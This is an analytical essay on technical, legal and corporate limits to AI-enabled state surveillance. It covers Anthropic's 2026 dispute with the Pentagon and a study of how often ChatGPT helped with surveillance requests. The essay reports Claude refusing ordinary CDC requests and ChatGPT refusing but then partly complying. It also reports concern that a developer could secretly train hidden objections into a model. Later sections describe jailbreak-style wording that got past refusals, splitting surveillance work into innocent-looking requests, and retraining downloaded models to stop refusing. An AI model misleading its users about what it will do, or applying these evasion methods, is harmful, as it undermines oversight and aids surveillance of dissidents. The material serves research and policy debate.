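In 2021 Apple proposed an unusually careful design in which an iPhone would compare photographs with codes for known images of child abuse before uploading them to Apple's storage service. A code could go on the list only if child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions had supplied it, and Apple would learn nothing about a customer's photographs until about 30 had matched. Critics warned that governments would demand that Apple add other images, such as protest posters. Apple promised to refuse, but abandoned the plan in 2022. An Apple executive later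 wrote that scanning for one kind of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance".

A government with enough power can also bypass the safeguards by connecting the same cameras and microphones to different software. The cryptography doesn't prevent this, because it controls only what one program reveals, and the sensors still record everything. Sensors that can detect only one thing are safer, since a new government would have to replace them before using the system against dissidents. Bostrom warns in a note that even a system that works as intended might inspire others that lack its democratic safeguards.

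### How the phone-records programme grew

After the 2001 attacks, Congress let the FBI obtain business records that were relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation. In *Statement of Julian Sanchez*, Sanchez (2013) told senators that a pattern was emerging in secret surveillance programmes, beginning with a power that people understood as limited when Congress passed it. From 2006 the government used the records law to collect details of nearly every phone call in the United States. It reasoned that the whole collection was relevant because some of the records would probably matter to a future investigation. This is an example of *function creep*, the gradual extension of a system beyond its original purpose.

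A secret court allowed the NSA to collect Americans' phone records but set rules, including that analysts could search for a number only if they had reasonable grounds to link it to terrorism. In early 2009 the NSA admitted that it had been automatically comparing new calls with a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met that standard. Just Security, a law and policy website, concluded that the agency had "routinely violated" the few rules protecting Americans in the database.

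Software that required proof of approval for each number would have rejected the 15,900 that had none. It would not have stopped the NSA from collecting everyone's records, because the court had accepted the government's interpretation of "relevant" and a cryptographic proof would have confirmed that the NSA had a valid order.

The evidence from the FBI's use of its other powers to demand call records is similarly mixed. In the post that Bostrom quotes, Sanchez listed abuses that the Justice Department's inspector general had found. Staff had made false statements to phone companies and the court, and had improperly obtained journalists' phone records. When others in the bureau discovered the problems, superiors tried to conceal them retroactively. Records that nobody could backdate would have made the concealment much harder, though the original statements would still have been false.

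### Encryption and what it leaves exposed

Messaging apps such as Signal use *end-to-end encryption*, so only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys to a message. Nielsen cites Signal as an example of what happens when the people in charge of a system try to put its users first. When American prosecutors demanded data about a Signal user in 2016, the developers could tell them only when the user had created the account and when it had last connected to the service.

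End-to-end encryption protects dissent better than a promise not to misuse messages, because the company carrying them has no readable copies to hand over, no matter who is in government. Police can still hack a suspect's phone or persuade the recipient to show them the conversation, but they have to do this one person at a time. Getting everyone's messages this way would be expensive, even if a language model could then read them for very little money.

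Governments often ask for access to encrypted messages. Cryptographers have designed schemes in which a decryption key works only after the police post a warrant to a public, tamper-evident record. In one version, the warrant unlocks only messages sent after a judge has approved it, so a new government could not read what its opponents wrote before it took power. Another version also unlocks older messages, which would help the police investigate past crimes but would remove that protection. Both versions would let governments read messages they otherwise could not, and a government that controlled the courts could post as many warrants as it liked.

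Encryption also doesn't protect a message before the sender encrypts it or after the recipient opens it, so the authorities in Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon could read it without breaking the encryption. If a law protected encryption but required a camera in every room, officials could still read messages as people wrote or opened them.

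## Limits set by AI companies and their models

Encryption and single-purpose sensors limit what a government can collect. It needs an AI model to analyse what it does collect, and a few private companies own most of the best ones. A company can forbid certain uses in its usage policy or contracts, monitor customers' accounts and ban those who break the rules, and train its models to decline some requests.

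A company loses much of this control inside a government's own networks. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the safeguards on Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, differed between ordinary customers and the Pentagon (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War).

| Safeguard | Ordinary customers | The Pentagon |
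|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Full list of forbidden uses | Shorter list, which still banned mass surveillance of Americans |
| Monitoring | Software detects harmful use and can sometimes intervene | Software records risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and cannot intervene |
| Training | Standard models | Dedicated models for national security work |

Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not change a model or shut it down after delivery. If analysts had used Claude to look for dissidents, the company would have found out only if somebody told it. Of the three safeguards, only the model's training could have stopped the analysts while they were searching.

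### Anthropic's refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always banned two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI selects and attacks targets without human involvement. The Pentagon did not treat these terms as a security risk at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

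That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree or be designated a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

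Anthropic's chief executive refused two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. His example was the purchase of commercial records, which AI can combine into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence work and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

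On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the main justification for it, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

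### The government's case

Hegseth's main argument was that the armed forces should make military decisions because they answer to an elected president and have to obey the law, whereas nobody elected Anthropic's executives. On this view, a supplier that forbids lawful uses is overruling both Congress and the Pentagon. The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the forbidden purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

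The government had practical objections too. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Commanders might not have time for that during an operation. He also worried about how Claude would behave, since nobody can fully inspect a large model. A developer with strong moral objections could secretly train a model to act on them, and testing might not reveal it.

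He cited two incidents as reasons for distrust. Claude had refused some requests from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

Anthropic had answers to much of this. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies also tested each new model before approving it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other model of its kind. The government's concern about hidden training is still reasonable, but it applies to every supplier whose model the Pentagon cannot fully inspect.

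### Conflicting court rulings

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She also found that the designation challenged in her court violated the statute it was based on, and that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before acting.

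Lin gave several reasons for doubting that the Pentagon feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security in the same week that he declared Anthropic a threat to it. Michael kept negotiating after the designation, and the government later discussed working with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other statute. In April it had refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges considered the financial risk to one company less serious than having courts manage military procurement during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority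 found Hegseth's decision reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in the *Lawfare* article *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree. News outlets had reported no decision by early December, so the Pentagon could still exclude Claude under the statute the Washington court had considered.

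Neither ruling decides whether the government may use AI to analyse data it has bought about Americans. Lin also accepted that the Pentagon can choose any supplier, so even if Anthropic finally won, the Pentagon would not have to accept the company's limits. The rulings matter more for what companies will dare to say. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the September decision could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. The public might then not learn what surveillance a government had asked for.

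Katsas's concern is also a problem for developers. A company can't monitor how its model is used on a secret network, so its most dependable protection against misuse there is to train the model to refuse. But the majority treated an unexpected refusal as a military danger, so a developer that relies on this protection may have more trouble selling to the Pentagon.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It also described mass domestic surveillance as a forbidden use, but it accepted the Pentagon's demand to allow all lawful uses and tied its limits to existing law. Anthropic had wanted a ban that applied even where such surveillance was legal. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* pointed out that OpenAI's deal did not explicitly prohibit using purchased data, Amodei's main example of legal surveillance.

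After this criticism, OpenAI said in early March that it would add a ban on deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with purchased data. The ban addressed the most obvious gap, but the word "deliberately" could leave another. An agency that bought the location records of every phone near a foreign embassy might argue that it was not deliberately monitoring the Americans whose phones were included.

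Hussain notes that OpenAI planned to provide its models only through the cloud. This was one practical advantage of its agreement because it could let the company keep its own checks running, whereas a customer with a copy of the model can run it without them. The protection these checks offer depends on what OpenAI's staff can see and whether they would stop a government customer. Amodei, who had just lost the Pentagon's business, called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his employees.

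Both companies' promises protect Americans but leave foreign surveillance mostly to the law, which is a large gap. The promises might not have helped the foreign students whom American officials investigated in 2025. Because those officials worked from a list of about 5,000 people, the government could also have argued that looking up named individuals is not "mass" surveillance.

### What banned accounts reveal

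Companies can see much more of what people do with ordinary accounts. In the February 2025 case, OpenAI banned users who were developing a tool to find human rights protests. They had also asked ChatGPT to write sales material and to analyse screenshots of announcements for Uyghur rights protests. The sales material described sending the results to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests abroad.

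OpenAI described more cases in October 2025. One banned user had asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of trips by Uyghurs and other people considered "high risk". OpenAI could see what the user requested, but not whether anyone built the system.

These cases are good evidence that people working on state surveillance find commercial models useful, even when the developer forbids such use. They don't show how common this use is, because OpenAI can report only the accounts it detects and chooses to disclose. A rise in bans could mean that misuse is growing or detection is improving. Hussain adds that OpenAI gave little detail about whether its automated filters had caught the activity.

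A ban also does limited damage to a surveillance project. The protest-monitoring tool appears to have run on a version of Llama, which Meta lets anyone download. The ban took away the developers' assistant for debugging and paperwork but didn't switch off the tool. Publishing the case may have done more good than the ban, because it warned exiles that someone was trying to monitor their protests.

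### Testing ChatGPT's refusals

Users have often already received help by the time a company bans their accounts, so it matters how often the model refuses. Hussain and a colleague tested this between March and May 2026 by entering 110 requests for help with surveillance on ChatGPT's free public website without logging in. Half were in plain language, and half used wording designed to get round the model's safeguards. A person read every answer and judged whether it gave substantive help.

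ChatGPT helped with 33 of the 55 plain requests, or 60 per cent. The researchers tried the other 22 again with a short addition meant to weaken the safeguards, and eight succeeded. Of the 55 disguised requests, 40 succeeded, or 73 per cent. The plain and disguised requests were for different things, so the gap between the two rates does not measure how much the disguise helped.

The next table combines both sets and leaves out the second attempts.

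| Type of request | Number | Share that received help |
|---|---|---|
| Combining several surveillance methods | 12 | 92% |
| Planning cameras, sensors and other equipment | 15 | 80% |
| Profiling or locating individuals | 17 | 71% |
| Inferring private facts about people | 16 | 69% |
| Writing surveillance software | 17 | 65% |
| Planning monitoring with little human review | 15 | 53% |
| Disinformation and censorship | 18 | 44% |

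ChatGPT was most likely to help with requests for the combined systems, which most resemble universal surveillance. But that category had only 12 requests, and the others were also small. Hussain observes that ChatGPT answered requests about equipment, profiling and code as routine technical questions.

The 66 per cent overall rate does not estimate how often ChatGPT would help a secret police force. The researchers refined their requests partly based on what worked, and included some with legitimate uses, such as face recognition across many cameras. They sent each request only once per attempt, and only one person made the final judgements, though two AI models agreed with that person on at least 84 per cent of the answers. OpenAI did not disclose which version of the model the website used, and newer models may behave differently.

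How much the help matters depends on who receives it. Hussain concedes that much of the information was probably available elsewhere and that a skilled surveillance engineer might not need it. A government with few engineers could gain more from an assistant that collects the information and adapts it to local conditions. The study tested only whether ChatGPT would help someone plan or build surveillance tools, not whether it would do the daily work of reading millions of messages and flagging some of them.

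### Comparing models

Two broader tests compare how different models respond to political misuse. *SocialHarmBench* contains 585 requests about 34 countries, covers seven subjects including surveillance, and uses software to score the answers. The *Dictatorship Eval* gives models authoritarian tasks at several levels of difficulty, from open requests to requests embedded in computer code. The embedded requests are closer to how an agency would use a model, since its programmers would have no reason to announce their purpose.

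Scores from such tests can be misleading. In Hussain's study, ChatGPT sometimes refused a request and then supplied code for a narrower version of it that could still do harm. The study applied the two scoring programs used for *SocialHarmBench* to four such answers, and both rated them as mostly or entirely harmless. A ranking based on those scores could therefore favour a model that refuses a request and then carries out part of it.

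### Ways around a refusal

A government that can't get one company's model can try another company. To misuse the five-key design, someone had to capture three bodies, but here a government needs only one willing supplier. If five companies each had an 80 per cent chance of refusing, independently, the chance that all five would refuse would be about 33 per cent. In February, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised the same concerns.

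Some governments can rely on their AI suppliers to cooperate. The Strategist's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* reports that the Chinese government's definition of AI safety puts the regime's security above human wellbeing. A Chinese developer that followed this definition might refuse to help a dissident but help the police find him.

Developers lose most of their remaining control when a model can be downloaded. They cannot ban users or see what they do, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing. The best downloadable model may be worse than the best commercial one, but much surveillance does not need the best model. Authorities detained people whom the Xinjiang platform flagged using simple rules, and a small model can sort openly stated opinions. A refusal by the leading companies would matter more for harder tasks, such as identifying careful pseudonymous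 writers.

An operator can also divide the work into tasks that look innocent. They might ask a model to translate some posts in one request, sort them by topic in another, and match names in two lists in a third. Political scientists, journalists and advertisers do all of these tasks, and a model trained to refuse them couldn't help. When a model sees only one message, it has no information about whether its answer will be used in an academic article or a police file.

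A company that monitors the whole account has a better chance of noticing that a surveillance task has been split into smaller requests. Classifying ten million private messages from one city is suspicious even if each request looks harmless. But this works only where the company can see the account, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. Split tasks are therefore harder to detect inside the agencies with the most data than among ordinary customers.

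Despite these weaknesses, refusal can delay a project, raise its cost and alert the public. Americans learned from Anthropic's refusal that the Pentagon wanted to remove a ban on mass surveillance, which they might not otherwise have known. But a company, like the general who would not lead his troops into Tiananmen Square, can stop a government only if the government can't find a replacement.

### Who should set the rules

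Many people who dislike mass surveillance are also uneasy about letting companies decide what governments may do. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios that neither the Pentagon nor a company, however well-intentioned, should write these rules in a democracy. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security thought it "completely reasonable" for the Pentagon to want full control within the law, but blamed the lack of clear rules for the distrust behind the dispute.

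Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official and co-author of the West Point experiment, disagreed that there was a regulatory vacuum. He thought the Pentagon already had adequate policies on AI and autonomous weapons, and that the quarrel was more about personalities and politics. His argument is less convincing for surveillance, where the commercial data loophole remains.

Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026) replies that companies' limits are essential while law and oversight are so weak. On this view, a company's ban is a temporary substitute for legislation. Protect Democracy filed a court brief for dozens of researchers at OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's competitors. The researchers agreed that AI should not be available for mass surveillance of Americans, but accepted that such a limit could be set in various ways.

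This reply is most convincing when the limit is fixed and the customer can read it before signing. A company that refuses to sell a service leaves the government free to buy it elsewhere or build its own, and leaves Congress free to pass a law. The reply is less convincing if officials have to phone a company for permission during an operation, as Michael said they would, because the company would then be judging individual government decisions. It would also be less convincing if one company's model became so much better than the others that the government could not do without it.

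The public has little say in what a company decides. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on the Pentagon during the negotiations, and its executives could later give up the remaining two without asking Congress or the people whose data the Pentagon would analyse.
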